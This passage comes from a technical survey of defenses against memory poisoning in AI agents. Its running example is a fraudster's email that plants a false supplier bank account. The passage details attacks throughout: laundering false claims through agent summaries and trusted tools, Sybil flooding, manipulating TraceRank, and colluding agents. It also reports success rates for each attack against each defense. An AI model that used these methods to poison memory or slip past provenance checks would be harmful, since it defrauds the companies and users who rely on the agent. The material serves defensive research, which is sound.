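All these methods depend on a node being able to refuse a link, but in agent memory Alder Paper cannot refuse a link to account 9902. Every message can therefore add an attack edge with no extra effort from the attacker. Because the number of attack edges has no limit, capping fakes at log n per edge does not cap the total.

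The operator could restore the bottleneck by passing trust only through relations that somebody other than the writer has confirmed. For example, a supplier could confirm its own bank details through a verified login. An attacker would then have to deceive or impersonate a person for each edge. Even so, letting through twenty fakes per edge may be acceptable for reducing spam on a social network, but not for an agent that makes payments.

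Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. Roughly, it can't judge strangers through chains of other people's opinions, do without any trusted authority, and also resist fake identities. They accept that Sybil attacks will happen and design their system to limit what attackers gain. A company that runs an agent for its own staff has an easier problem than the open networks they have in mind. Its reputation system doesn't need to be trustless, because the company can verify its writers and choose its own trust seeds.

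### TraceRank and payments between agents

Open networks of agents have no operator who can do this. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes TraceRank for agents that buy data or computing from services they know nothing about. The agents pay through x402, a protocol for small cryptocurrency payments over the web, and every payment is public. TraceRank treats each payment as the payer's endorsement of the service.

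Some addresses start with a seed reputation s, taken from outside evidence such as a trading record, and the rest start at zero. The score of service i is then

r(i) = s(i) + c · Σ w(j,i) · r(j)

Here w(j,i) is payer j's share of everything paid to i. Before computing the shares, TraceRank replaces each payment with the logarithm of one plus its dollar value, so that large payments count for less, and discounts older payments. The search tool multiplies each service's score by how well its description matches the agent's request.

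Shi and Joo illustrate the idea with two invented services. A spam service has received 10,000 payments of $1 from new wallets, and a background-check service has received 50 payments, worth $5,000 in all, from established traders. The spam service has more payments and a higher total value, but it scores zero under TraceRank because its payers have no reputation to pass on, however many of them there are. Shi and Joo report no experiments, so the case for TraceRank rests on its formula.

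The formula has weaknesses that the example doesn't show. Because the shares add up to one, a service's score depends on the average reputation of its payers. One payment from a trader with a reputation of 1 gives a service the same score as 50 payments from 50 such traders. A spam service would therefore do best to replace its fake customers with one real one.

Fake customers are more useful for lowering a competitor's score. Suppose each trader paid the background-check service $100, and the 10,000 new wallets paid it $1 each at about the same time. The traders' share of the service's income, as TraceRank counts it, would fall to about 3%, and the service's score would fall by 97%. TraceRank applies the logarithm to each payment separately, which hardly reduces very small payments, so only about $230 in one-cent payments would be enough to halve the score.

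TraceRank also doesn't divide a payer's reputation among the services it pays, whereas TrustRank divides a page's trust among its links. Suppose a trader with a reputation of 1 makes one payment to an attacker's address, which has no other income. At c = 0.85, that address scores 0.85. The attacker can then use that address to pay any number of its own new services, and each scores 0.72, not far below the 0.85 of the genuine background-check service. If TraceRank divided reputation, those services would have to share the trust passed on from the attacker's address.

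Honest newcomers start with a trust score of zero, as they do under TrustRank and EigenTrust. The search tool multiplies this score by how well a result matches the query, so a newcomer's result appears at the bottom of the list even when it is exactly what an agent is looking for.

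## Scoring relations instead of pages

To protect the payment to Alder Paper, a trust score has to rank the claim about account 4417 above the claim about account 9902. TrustRank can't do this on an ordinary memory graph, because a link there means something different from a link on the web. TrustRank works better if the graph has nodes for sources and claims, but trust then reaches only claims from trusted sources. Other methods go further by estimating how accurate each source is, or by checking how well a relation fits the rest of the graph.

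### Why a relation is not an endorsement

A hyperlink is an endorsement by the page's owner, but any writer can attach a claim to Alder Paper, and the resulting edge looks the same whoever wrote it. Suppose an auditor has checked that Alder Paper is a genuine company, and the operator makes it the only trust seed. Links run from the supplier to its two accounts, and c = 0.85. Nothing links to Alder Paper, so its score is just the restart share, 0.15. It passes on 85% of that, divided between the accounts:

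t(4417) = t(9902) = 0.85 × 0.15/2 ≈ 0.064

A more thorough audit of the supplier wouldn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the supplier is honest. TrustRank has the same limitation because it scores nodes, and a false relation can join two trustworthy nodes. If account 9902 belonged to another genuine supplier, a high score for the account might be correct, but the claim that it belongs to Alder Paper would still be false.

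Both problems disappear if each claim becomes a node and links run only from sources to the claims they make. The vendor file links to "Alder Paper has bank account 4417", and the fraudster's email links to "Alder Paper has bank account 9902". With the vendor file as the only seed, the true claim scores 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13 and the false one scores 0. The fraudster can send more emails but can't create a link that starts at the vendor file.

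This graph needs two changes to be useful. First, each claim should get the full score instead of a share of it. A real vendor file lists many suppliers, and if it had 500 accounts, TrustRank would divide the file's trust among them and give each true claim about 0.0003. Splitting may suit web pages, but a finance department doesn't become less reliable about Alder Paper by recording 499 other suppliers.

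Second, any claim missing from the seed, here the vendor file, scores 0, whether it is true or false. Trust could spread further if it also passed from a claim back to the other sources that make it, since a source that agrees with the vendor file is probably more reliable than one that doesn't. But a fraudster can exploit this by writing in an email that Alder Paper is moving from account 4417 to account 9902. The email then shares a true claim with the vendor file, that Alder Paper uses account 4417. If the walk can cross links in both directions, the false claim's score rises from 0 to 0.10, while the true claim scores 0.36.

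### Estimating the accuracy of sources and claims together

Truth discovery methods weigh agreement between sources by each source's estimated accuracy. They assume that a source is accurate if its claims are probably true, and that a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it. An algorithm can start by giving every source the same accuracy, estimate the probability that each claim is true, update the accuracies from those probabilities, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

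TruthFinder (Yin et al., 2007) is an early example. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) explains that TruthFinder scores a claim by the probability that at least one of its sources is right. A claim with two sources that are each right half the time scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The score ignores sources that support a different value, and it is too high unless a damping factor reduces it.

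Dong and colleagues compare the competing values directly. If there are n possible false values and a source has accuracy A, its vote has the weight

nA/(1 − A)

The algorithm multiplies the weights of all the sources behind each value. A value that no source has proposed gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then divides each result by the total for all values to get probabilities.

Suppose the vendor file is 95% accurate, an unknown sender is 50% accurate, and there are 100 possible false accounts. The vendor file's vote weighs 1,900 and an email's weighs 100. With one email, the probability is 0.91 for account 4417 and 0.05 for account 9902. A second email changes these to 0.16 and 0.83.

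The two strangers' emails outweigh the vendor file because the formula assumes that sources make mistakes independently. Honest mistakes rarely coincide when there are 100 ways to be wrong, so agreement seems to be strong evidence of truth. The problem is worse for real bank accounts, because the two emails in this example win whenever there are more than 19 possible false values, and account numbers allow millions.

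### Telling confirmation from repetition

Copy detection addresses this by estimating which sources are independent. Accurate sources will share many true values, so agreement on those is weak evidence of copying. Agreement on a false value is much stronger evidence.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and made some errors.

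| Scientist | Correct employer | Sources that give it | Wrong employers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (source 2), Microsoft (source 5) |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | 1 and 2 | University of Wisconsin (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | All five | None |
| Carey | UC Irvine | 1 | AT&T (source 2), BEA (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | University of Washington (sources 3, 4 and 5) |

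A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The copy detector first estimates a 0.87 probability of copying between sources 1 and 2, and 0.99 for each pair among the other three. The algorithm discounts the likely copies and votes again. Sources 1 and 2 now appear to share only true values, so their probability of copying drops to 0.18, while the probability for the other three stays high. This corrects Dewitt and Halevy. The algorithm gets Carey right once it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

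The strength of each clue depends on the model's settings. On real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 false values, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. With these settings, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

The algorithm starts with a 20% probability that any two sources are dependent. If ten emails mention only account 9902 and the algorithm already rates that account as false, it raises the probability to 99% and counts the ten emails together as about 1.3 votes. A thousand emails would count for no more. If it rates the account as true, it raises the probability only to 23% and counts the ten emails as 4.7 votes. Copy detection therefore works much better if it starts from some claims that a person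 has checked. Treating the vendor file's accounts as true from the beginning would provide such claims.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Source accuracy, without copy detection | 79% |
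| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Copy detection alone | 83% |
| Copy detection and source accuracy | 87% |
| The same, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

They also found that the most copied bookstores were not especially accurate. A majority vote among the top ten got only 58% of the books right. An agent memory that gave the most weight to whatever its other sources repeated most would have the same problem.

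The bookstores were not trying to deceive anyone, so Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers. The attackers faced 25 other sources, only five of them independent, and all gave the same false value for each target. The number of attackers needed depended on how they behaved on other subjects:

| The lead attacker's other claims | How the rest fill in other claims | Values to falsify | Attackers needed |
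|---|---|---|---|
| All true, or half false | Copy everything | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| Half false | Copy 80%, invent the rest | 1 | About 500 |
| Half false | Copy 50%, invent the rest | 1 | 6 |
| Half false | Copy 50%, invent the rest | 50 | At most 100 |
| All true | Copy 80%, invent the rest | 1 | 4 |
| All true | Copy 80%, invent the rest | 5 | More than 700 |

Attackers fail if they rely on repetition alone, but four can succeed if one has a perfect record on everything else and the others differ enough to seem independent. The method protects many values at once much better than it protects a single one, and payment fraud may need only one false account.

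### Separating unreliable sources from faulty extraction

A source can also look unreliable because software extracted its claims incorrectly. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) address this problem in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, which describes a system they built at Google. In that system, extraction errors were far more common than false statements on the pages.

In their example, five programs extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight pages. Four pages list USA, two list Kenya, and two list no nationality. The programs make so many mistakes that USA and Kenya each appear 12 times in the output, so counting every combination of page and program as a separate source gives a tie. When the system gives more weight to the better programs, it can infer what the pages probably contain, and it assigns USA a probability of 0.995.

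The system repeats four estimates: whether each page really makes each claim, which claims are true, how accurate each source is, and how reliable each extraction program is. A source's accuracy is the average probability of its claims, weighted by the probability that it made them:

accuracy = Σ P(source makes claim) · P(claim is true) / Σ P(source makes claim)

A claim that the source probably never made has almost no effect on its score.

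Dong and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion relations that 16 extraction programs had taken from the web, and scored 119 million pages. They examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Accuracy was almost unrelated to PageRank, which uses links to measure popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank and all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

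Starting from known facts helped here too. When the system set its initial scores using Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, its average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so the improvement may be overstated.

Agent memory offers less evidence for each of these estimates. Usually a single language model extracts the relations, so there are no other programs to compare it with, and running the same model twice may repeat the same mistake. Many sources also yield too few relations to judge. On the web, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five, and the system merged small pages from the same website to get enough data. The equivalent for email would be to merge senders from the same domain. That is reasonable for a company's own domain, but on a public mail service it would group a fraudster with thousands of honest people.

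Dong and colleagues' system can also score a website separately for each type of relation. This would help against an attacker who builds a good record on easy subjects. A sender who has been right about Alder Paper's address and opening hours would have no record on bank accounts. In the manual check, 12 of the 100 websites had high scores but too few informative claims. One was a Hindi film site whose extracted facts mostly stated that its films were in Hindi.

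The Google system did not detect copying, because comparing billions of sources required too much computation. A company's memory may have only thousands of sources, so the comparison is more practical. In the bookstore test, comparing 877 sources took about three minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The comparison must also count an agent's summary of an email as a copy of the email, or a claim in the email will seem to have two sources.

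### Judging a relation by its surroundings

Some methods ignore sources and check whether a relation fits the rest of the graph. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) distinguishes this from knowledge graph completion, which ranks candidates for a missing value. Judging a relation means deciding whether one complete statement is true, and a plausible candidate can still be false.

A well-known method comes from Jia, Xiang and Chen (2018), in *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph*. It combines three scores in a small neural network:

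- The first spreads a quantity outward from the relation's entity, much as PageRank does, and measures how much reaches the value. More relations between two nodes make the link between them stronger.
- The second gives every entity and relation type a list of numbers, and checks whether adding the relation's numbers to the entity's gives roughly the value's.
- The third looks for other paths that support the relation. For example, a person's birth in a city and the city's location in a country support a claim about the person's nationality.

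Jia and colleagues tested the method on FB15K, a subset of Freebase with 592,213 relations among 14,951 entities. They made an equal number of false relations, such as Newton's nationality being American, by replacing one part of a true relation with something that appears in the same position elsewhere. The combined method classified about 98% of the test relations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The score based on PageRank was the weakest of the three, at 81% on its own.

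These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on agent memory. Jia and colleagues built the graph from all the true relations, including those in the test, and none of the false ones. The method may therefore have recognized some true relations by their own edges, but in a poisoned memory the false relation has an edge too. FB15K also contains many pairs of relations that state the same fact in opposite directions, such as "directed by" and "director of". TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues warn that such pairs inflate scores for graph completion. The pairs could also make supporting paths easier to find.

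Later methods use more context. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes CAGED, which treats each relation as a node and learns to estimate its credibility. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also checks whether relations contradict the attributes of entities. This might catch a fraudster who gave a French account for a supplier that has only operated in Canada. Such methods are useful for ordinary errors, which are common. The survey reports that about 26% of the relations in NELL, an automatically built graph, were wrong.

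None of this distinguishes the two accounts if they occupy the same position in the graph. Suppose each account connects only to Alder Paper, through the same relation type. Swapping their labels would leave the graph unchanged, so a score based only on its structure must be the same for both. Cheng and Friedman used the same reasoning in their proof about fake identities. ShadowMerge creates almost this situation by giving a false value the same entity and relation type as the true one.

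An attacker can also choose false relations that a structural method would score as likely. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) does something similar for defense, adding false relations to a company's graph to make the graph less useful to a thief. It uses graph completion to choose plausible links and a language model to invent entities that fit their neighbors. A detector that looked for unusual graph structure found only 4.1% of 252,145 false relations. That detector relied on simple statistics, such as the number of links at a node, so a more advanced method might find more. But an attacker who can run the same kind of model as the defender can test false relations until one passes.

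*Less is More* (2025) instead asks a language model to rate each extracted relation and drops those that score below a threshold. This can remove nonsense and obvious extraction errors, but not a false account number that looks like a real one.

### An evidence graph for new memories

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments*, combine information about the source with the content of each new memory. When an agent contributes a memory, the system gives it a credibility score:

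credibility = λ₁ · similarity + λ₂ · stability + λ₃ · consistency

Similarity compares the memory with what the same agent wrote before. Stability reflects the agent's behavior over its last 100 tasks, and consistency is higher when the memory conflicts less with the knowledge graph. The λ values set the weight of each part. These scores weight the links in an evidence graph. A second model learns to separate honest memories from poisoned ones, and the system combines both results into a probability of poisoning.

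Liu and colleagues tested the system in a robotics simulation with 60 scenarios, each involving four to eight agents. The agents produced about 214,000 memories, and the researchers injected 12,000 poisoned ones. Given a randomly chosen poisoned memory and a randomly chosen honest one, the system would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the best of five other detectors. The share of runs in which agents misbehaved fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, and from 24.5% to 4.8% when poisoned memories made up 10% of the total.

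The system also flagged 2.3% of honest memories. Even this low rate can produce many false alarms, because honest memories usually far outnumber poisoned ones. If one memory in 200 were poisoned and the rate stayed the same, the system would raise more than four false alarms for every poisoned memory it caught, even if it caught them all.

The repair rule has a more serious weakness for payments. The system isolates or rewrites a memory when this score exceeds 0.75:

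0.5 · probability of poisoning + 0.3 · spread + 0.2 · conflict

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a memory that has not yet spread to other agents can score at most 0.7. A false account would therefore stay in memory until other agents had used it, and by then the company might have paid the fraudster. A rule for payments should be able to act on a high probability of poisoning and a conflict with existing knowledge before the memory spreads.

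In one of the study's three attacks, several agents insert false memories that support one another, much as pages in a link farm do. Liu and colleagues write that the system remains effective against all three attacks, but they report results only by the proportion of poisoned memories, so it is unclear how well the system works against colluding agents. They also don't report separate results for honest memories about new subjects, which the formula puts at a disadvantage because they differ from what the agent wrote before. The second model may learn the same bias, since its training uses low-credibility memories as examples of what to reject.

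### Claims that are new, true and made by one source

Much of what an agent needs to remember has only one source at first. When a new supplier sends its bank details, for example, the supplier may be the only source for them. A method that waits for other sources to agree would reject this information, and structural methods would find few paths to support it.

The voting formula from the bookstore study sensibly assigns an uncontradicted claim from a single source a probability equal to that source's accuracy. A new claim from a customer who has been right 95% of the time therefore gets a probability of 0.95 without any confirmation.

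New sources are hard to score because they have no record. Google's system started them at 0.8 by default, so an honest new supplier and one invented by a fraudster would get the same initial score. A lower default would reduce trust in both. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can estimate trust between parties from a graph of their existing relationships. The models did better than other methods when there were few labeled examples, as is probably the case for a company with little experience of fraud. But they were vulnerable to attacks that altered the graph, and they would have no basis for estimating trust in a sender with no relationships.

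*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) avoids penalizing a claim just for being new. A language model first assesses how well the source text supports the relation, then compares the relation with up to 30 earlier ones. The system adjusts its confidence as follows:

| Result of the comparison | Adjustment | Final confidence, if it was 0.80 before |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier relation supports it | +0.15 | 0.95 |
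| It refines an earlier relation | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| It is new | 0 | 0.80 |
| It contradicts an earlier relation | −0.30 | 0.50 |

This treats a lack of confirmation differently from a contradiction, which helps honest newcomers. However, the adjustment depends on what memory already contains. If a fraudster's account arrives first, the supplier's real account will lose 0.30 for contradicting it. A second fraudulent email could gain 0.15 for supporting the first, unless the system recognizes the repetition. When an account changes, the score also depends heavily on the label. A notice that Alder Paper has moved banks would end at 0.50 if the model labeled it a contradiction, but at 0.90 if it labeled it a refinement. KEPo presents a false claim as the latest stage of a true history, which might well encourage the model to label it a refinement.

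One independent check can remove most of this uncertainty. Under the voting formula with 100 possible false values, a claim from one source with an accuracy of 0.8 has a 0.8 probability of being true. If a second, equally accurate source independently gives the same value, the probability rises above 0.999. For a change of bank details, the check could be a call to Alder Paper on a number the company already had. A number taken from the new email would connect the caller to the fraudster, and the formula would count the fraudster's answer as confirmation.

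## Trust inherited through summaries and derived facts

An agent rarely keeps a message as it arrived. Suppose the payment agent reads the fraudster's email along with two genuine ones and writes itself a note: "Alder Paper now takes payment at account 9902." The company trusts its agent, so the note would get a high trust score if the score depended only on who wrote it. To score the note correctly, the memory has to record which email the account number came from.

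### How a summary hides its source

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries lose this information. They had language models turn web pages, emails and other outside content into short memories. A memory counted as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmation. On tasks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, travel and office messages, the models laundered at least 96% of the malicious cases.

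Laundered memories don't always do harm straight away. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories, 99% of cases were laundered but only 8% led to the attacker's action. These tests prompted the models to write helpful memories but not to track sources, so a more careful prompt might do better.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to launder content. The first is the agent's own summary, as in the note about account 9902. The second is an echo from a trusted tool. If the company's accounting tool imports supplier emails, it may return account 9902, and the memory then records the tool as the source. The third is manufactured agreement, where an attacker plants several matching items, perhaps under Sybil identities, so that they seem to confirm one another.

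### How MAP-Graph scores a record by its ancestry

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) presents a shared memory that tracks where records came from. Whenever an agent writes a record, the software links it to the records the agent had retrieved and the sources the agent could see at that point, so the agent doesn't have to name its sources. The links form a graph of agents, sources, memories and actions, separate from any graph of suppliers and accounts.

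Each record then gets a score called path trust:

path trust = S · I · F · P · V · A, limited to between 0 and 1

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| S, source trust | The lowest trust label among the record's original sources, or 0.80 if it has no recorded source |
| I, path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if the ancestry includes anything untrusted, by 0.45 if anything private and by 0.15 if anything revoked |
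| F, transformation | 1, minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each rewriting, but at least 0.35 |
| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 |
| V, verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| A, writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

Suppose the vendor file has a trust label of 1, and the fraudulent email has a label of 0.3 and is marked untrusted. Compare a summary of the vendor file alone with a summary of both:

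- Vendor file only: 1 × 1 × 0.87 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.87
- Vendor file and email: 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.07

An attacker gains little by mixing a good source with a bad one, because the summary S takes the lowest label among its sources. The attacker would gain far more if the software failed to record the link to the bad source. A record with no recorded ancestry scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, more than ten times the score of the summary that includes the email. The method therefore depends on the software recording every link.

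To retrieve records, MAP-Graph first removes those the agent is not allowed to read. It then multiplies each remaining record's similarity to the question by its path trust and returns the five with the highest scores.

A second check runs when the agent proposes an action. Path trust must reach 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones, which would presumably include paying a supplier. The gate applies this threshold to the most trusted supporting record. It also blocks a high-risk action outright if any supporting record has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

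Under the blocking rule, a fraudster could stop the payment agent from making a genuine payment to Alder Paper just by getting an untrusted email retrieved alongside the true account. The threshold could instead let a fraudulent payment to account 9902 through. If the email had a middling trust score but no "untrusted" mark, a reliable record of Alder Paper's address might be enough to pass the gate, since only the highest score counts.

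Repeated rewriting can also lower a summary's trust below the threshold. The summary of the vendor file passes with 0.87, but one more rewrite would lower its trust to 0.84 and stop the payment, even if the account number were still correct.

### Which parts of MAP-Graph stop poisoning

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research. Some tasks contained poisoned, private or revoked records, and others were clean. The system had to allow each proposed action or choose a safer response, such as blocking it or asking for another check. A task counted as a success if the system allowed a permitted action or gave any safer response to a forbidden one. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part, and with two simpler systems.

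| System | Success | Exactly the right response | Attacks that succeeded, poisoned tasks | Unsafe actions, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Without path trust | 87.4% | 56.4% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Without the permission filter | 96.0% | 78.6% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Without the rules on bad ancestry | 70.7% | 43.2% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Without the gate | 69.4% | 42.6% | 34.9% | 27.0% |
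| Each record's own labels, no ancestry | 74.7% | 46.4% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| No memory | 65.5% | 40.4% | 33.6% | 28.8% |

The success figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that blocked every action would score 64%. But MAP-Graph also allowed 90% of the clean tasks, so it didn't succeed just by blocking everything.

Tracing ancestry clearly helped, since a system with the same kinds of labels that checked only the current record let through 36% of the attacks. Removing path trust made no difference on the poisoned tasks, where the fixed rules still stopped every attack, but it let more unsafe actions through on other tasks. Removing the permission filter raised the success rate, but it also let every unauthorized read the researchers observed succeed.

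Of the full system's 737 inexact responses, 601 were safe alternatives and 95 were unnecessary interventions. The other 41 were forbidden actions that it allowed, all in tasks designed to test how it handles an action's risk.

The benchmark supplies the trust labels, so these results depend on somebody having already identified the bad sources. The memory also started fresh for each task, but in a real company a poisoned relation might pass through months of summaries.

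### Multiplying, averaging or taking the lowest score

Path trust takes the minimum score over sources and then multiplies it by other factors. To see how the choice between minimum and multiplication matters, suppose the vendor file has a trust of 0.95, the email has 0.2, and each rewrite by the agent has 0.9.

| Path | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor file, two rewritings | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
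| Vendor file, eight rewritings | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Email, two rewritings | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Email, eight rewritings | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Averaging is unsafe because every rewriting by a trusted agent raises the email's score. An attacker would only need to keep the agent summarizing.

Taking the minimum prevents this, since no number of trusted steps can raise a record's trust above that of its least trusted source. But it ignores errors that accumulate. If each rewriting has a 10% chance of garbling the account number, only 43% of records still have the correct number after eight rewritings.

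The product accounts for those errors, but it can rank a new claim from an unknown source above an older, well-sourced one. For example, after eight rewritings, the vendor file's account would rank below a new email with a trust of 0.5.

It seems best to use the minimum to decide what a record may authorize and the product to judge whether its text is still accurate. When accuracy has fallen too far, the agent can reread the number in the vendor file.

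### Capping trust by source

Nous, the memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, stores a probability for each candidate value, such as each of Alder Paper's possible accounts, and updates these probabilities according to the reliability of each new statement. When a language model judged reliability by wording alone, it gave confidently worded false statements ("Confirmed", "verified") an average score of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. Nous therefore caps a statement's reliability based on its source.

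In a simulation, four trusted statements established a true value, and an attacker then repeated a false one up to 50 times through a channel with trust 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the capped version, but ten repeats defeated a majority count, and a single repeat defeated the version that judged wording alone.

The flood failed because repeating a statement of low reliability makes its value less likely. With two candidate values, each statement of reliability r multiplies the odds of its value by r/(1 − r). Each repeat therefore divides the odds by four at r = 0.2 but multiplies them by 1.5 at r = 0.6, where 50 repeats multiply them by more than 600 million. In the simulation, the defense likewise held at any volume when channel trust was 0.5 or lower, and failed above about 0.55. The formula also spreads the remaining 1 − r over all the other values, so a third candidate would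 lower the reliability above which repetition helps the attacker from 1/2 to 1/3. An attacker might create a third candidate by mentioning another false account.

The cap fails against laundering, in which a false statement passes through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's trust level. Attacks that did this succeeded every time. They failed again when the statement kept the low trust of its original source. Preserving that low trust in practice requires taint tracking, which means following untrusted content through every tool and summary that handles it. The study notes this requirement but doesn't implement it.

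The cap also makes the memory slow to accept true corrections from low-trust sources, such as a genuine notice that Alder Paper had changed banks. When corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest cases.

### Binding a record to its origin

Louck counters laundering by labeling content when it arrives, according to the channel that delivered it, and copying that label to everything derived from it. No later summary or tool can raise the label, and neither can any number of matching emails.

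The case for this design rests on a small formal model of a memory with three slots, up to two sessions and an attacker who can launder content. A program checked every state the model could reach and established three results:

- A defense that relies on content, or on derivation links that laundering can erase, lets an untrusted record cause a harmful action.
- Without labels attached at the time of writing, such an action is also possible.
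- With origin labels and strict rules for raising trust, none of the 3,270 reachable states is unsafe.

Louck extends the third result to larger memories with a further argument, part of it by hand.

The first result doesn't rule out every use of ancestry. An origin label that passes to derived records is also a form of ancestry, but the software assigns it and the attacker can't remove it. MAP-Graph's automatic links are closer to this kind of label than links that a language model infers from the text.

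Under Louck's rules, the agent may pay account 9902 on the strength of the email only if two independent trusted parties confirm the account, or if the user approves that exact payment. The approval covers one account and one amount, and works once. Louck tested the design with eight language models against simplified versions of other defenses:

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
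|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Origin labels | 0% | 0% |

Origin labels blocked no legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. Legitimate actions based on a single untrusted source always needed the user's approval, which could become tiresome at a company with many new suppliers.

The guarantee assumes that every label is correct and that the confirming parties are independent. Louck tested the second assumption by having attackers compromise two confirming parties that shared a source. The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the system only counted confirmations, and never when it accounted for the shared source. When attackers compromised two parties separately, they succeeded 67% of the time under both methods. For Alder Paper, a payment system that copies its accounts from the vendor file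 shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Origin labels also restrict only actions. The agent could still tell a manager that Alder Paper uses account 9902, and if the manager repeated this, it would re-enter memory as a trusted user's statement. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that origin labels alone don't detect when user messages have been replayed, reordered or left out. For example, if a summary kept "pay account 9902" but dropped "wait until the bank calls back", the remaining instruction would be misleading but still have the right origin.

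### A firewall that follows each claim

Xu and colleagues propose a similar defense, which they call a memory firewall. Its central rule is that summarizing a claim must not increase its authority:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

The only exception is a recorded confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action. Because the rule applies to each claim separately, a summary can contain a trusted address and an untrusted account number. Before a payment, the firewall looks up the sources for the account number itself, so the trusted address doesn't make account 9902 more trusted. If the firewall can't tell which record supports the number, it assumes the least trusted candidate does.

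The firewall blocked every unauthorized high-risk action in the tests. Removing parts of it showed that the labels have to be kept outside the text. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 87% of the time without a defense. Filtering the summaries afterwards left the rate at 87%, because the summaries no longer showed their sources. When the source was written into the summary without a firewall to enforce it, the rate was 97%.

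The firewall handles missing labels much better than false ones. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. In contrast, 9% of attacks succeeded when attackers forged 10% of the confirmations, and 11% succeeded when 10% of the risk labels were too low.

### When the derivation links are estimates

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every record cryptographically to prove who wrote it. The agent's note about account 9902 would still pass this check, because the agent did write it. *MemLineage* therefore also estimates how strongly each earlier record influenced a new one, for example by asking a second language model. It treats a record as untrusted if a chain of strong influence connects it to an outside source.

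Distrust stops spreading along a chain of summaries if any link is weaker than the threshold. Ouyang and Hou consider a case where the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before, so the fifth has a strength of only 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would catch the first summary but miss the fifth, so they recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length. A lower threshold counts more weak influences, so it will probably also mark a larger number of honest notes as untrusted.

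In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. Louck tested derivation links in a version modelled on MemLineage and got less favorable results. That version trusted a record when the evidence about its ancestry was inconclusive. Distrusting such records cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked. Distrusting such records also blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear.

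### Revoked facts that the agent still reads

A record can have a good source and still be out of date. Suppose Alder Paper really does close account 4417 and the vendor file gets a new number. The old relation came from the vendor file, so it still passes every check on its origin, and the memory has to withdraw it in a separate step.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five memory systems do this. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the results to an agent. In one of their nine scenarios, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000.

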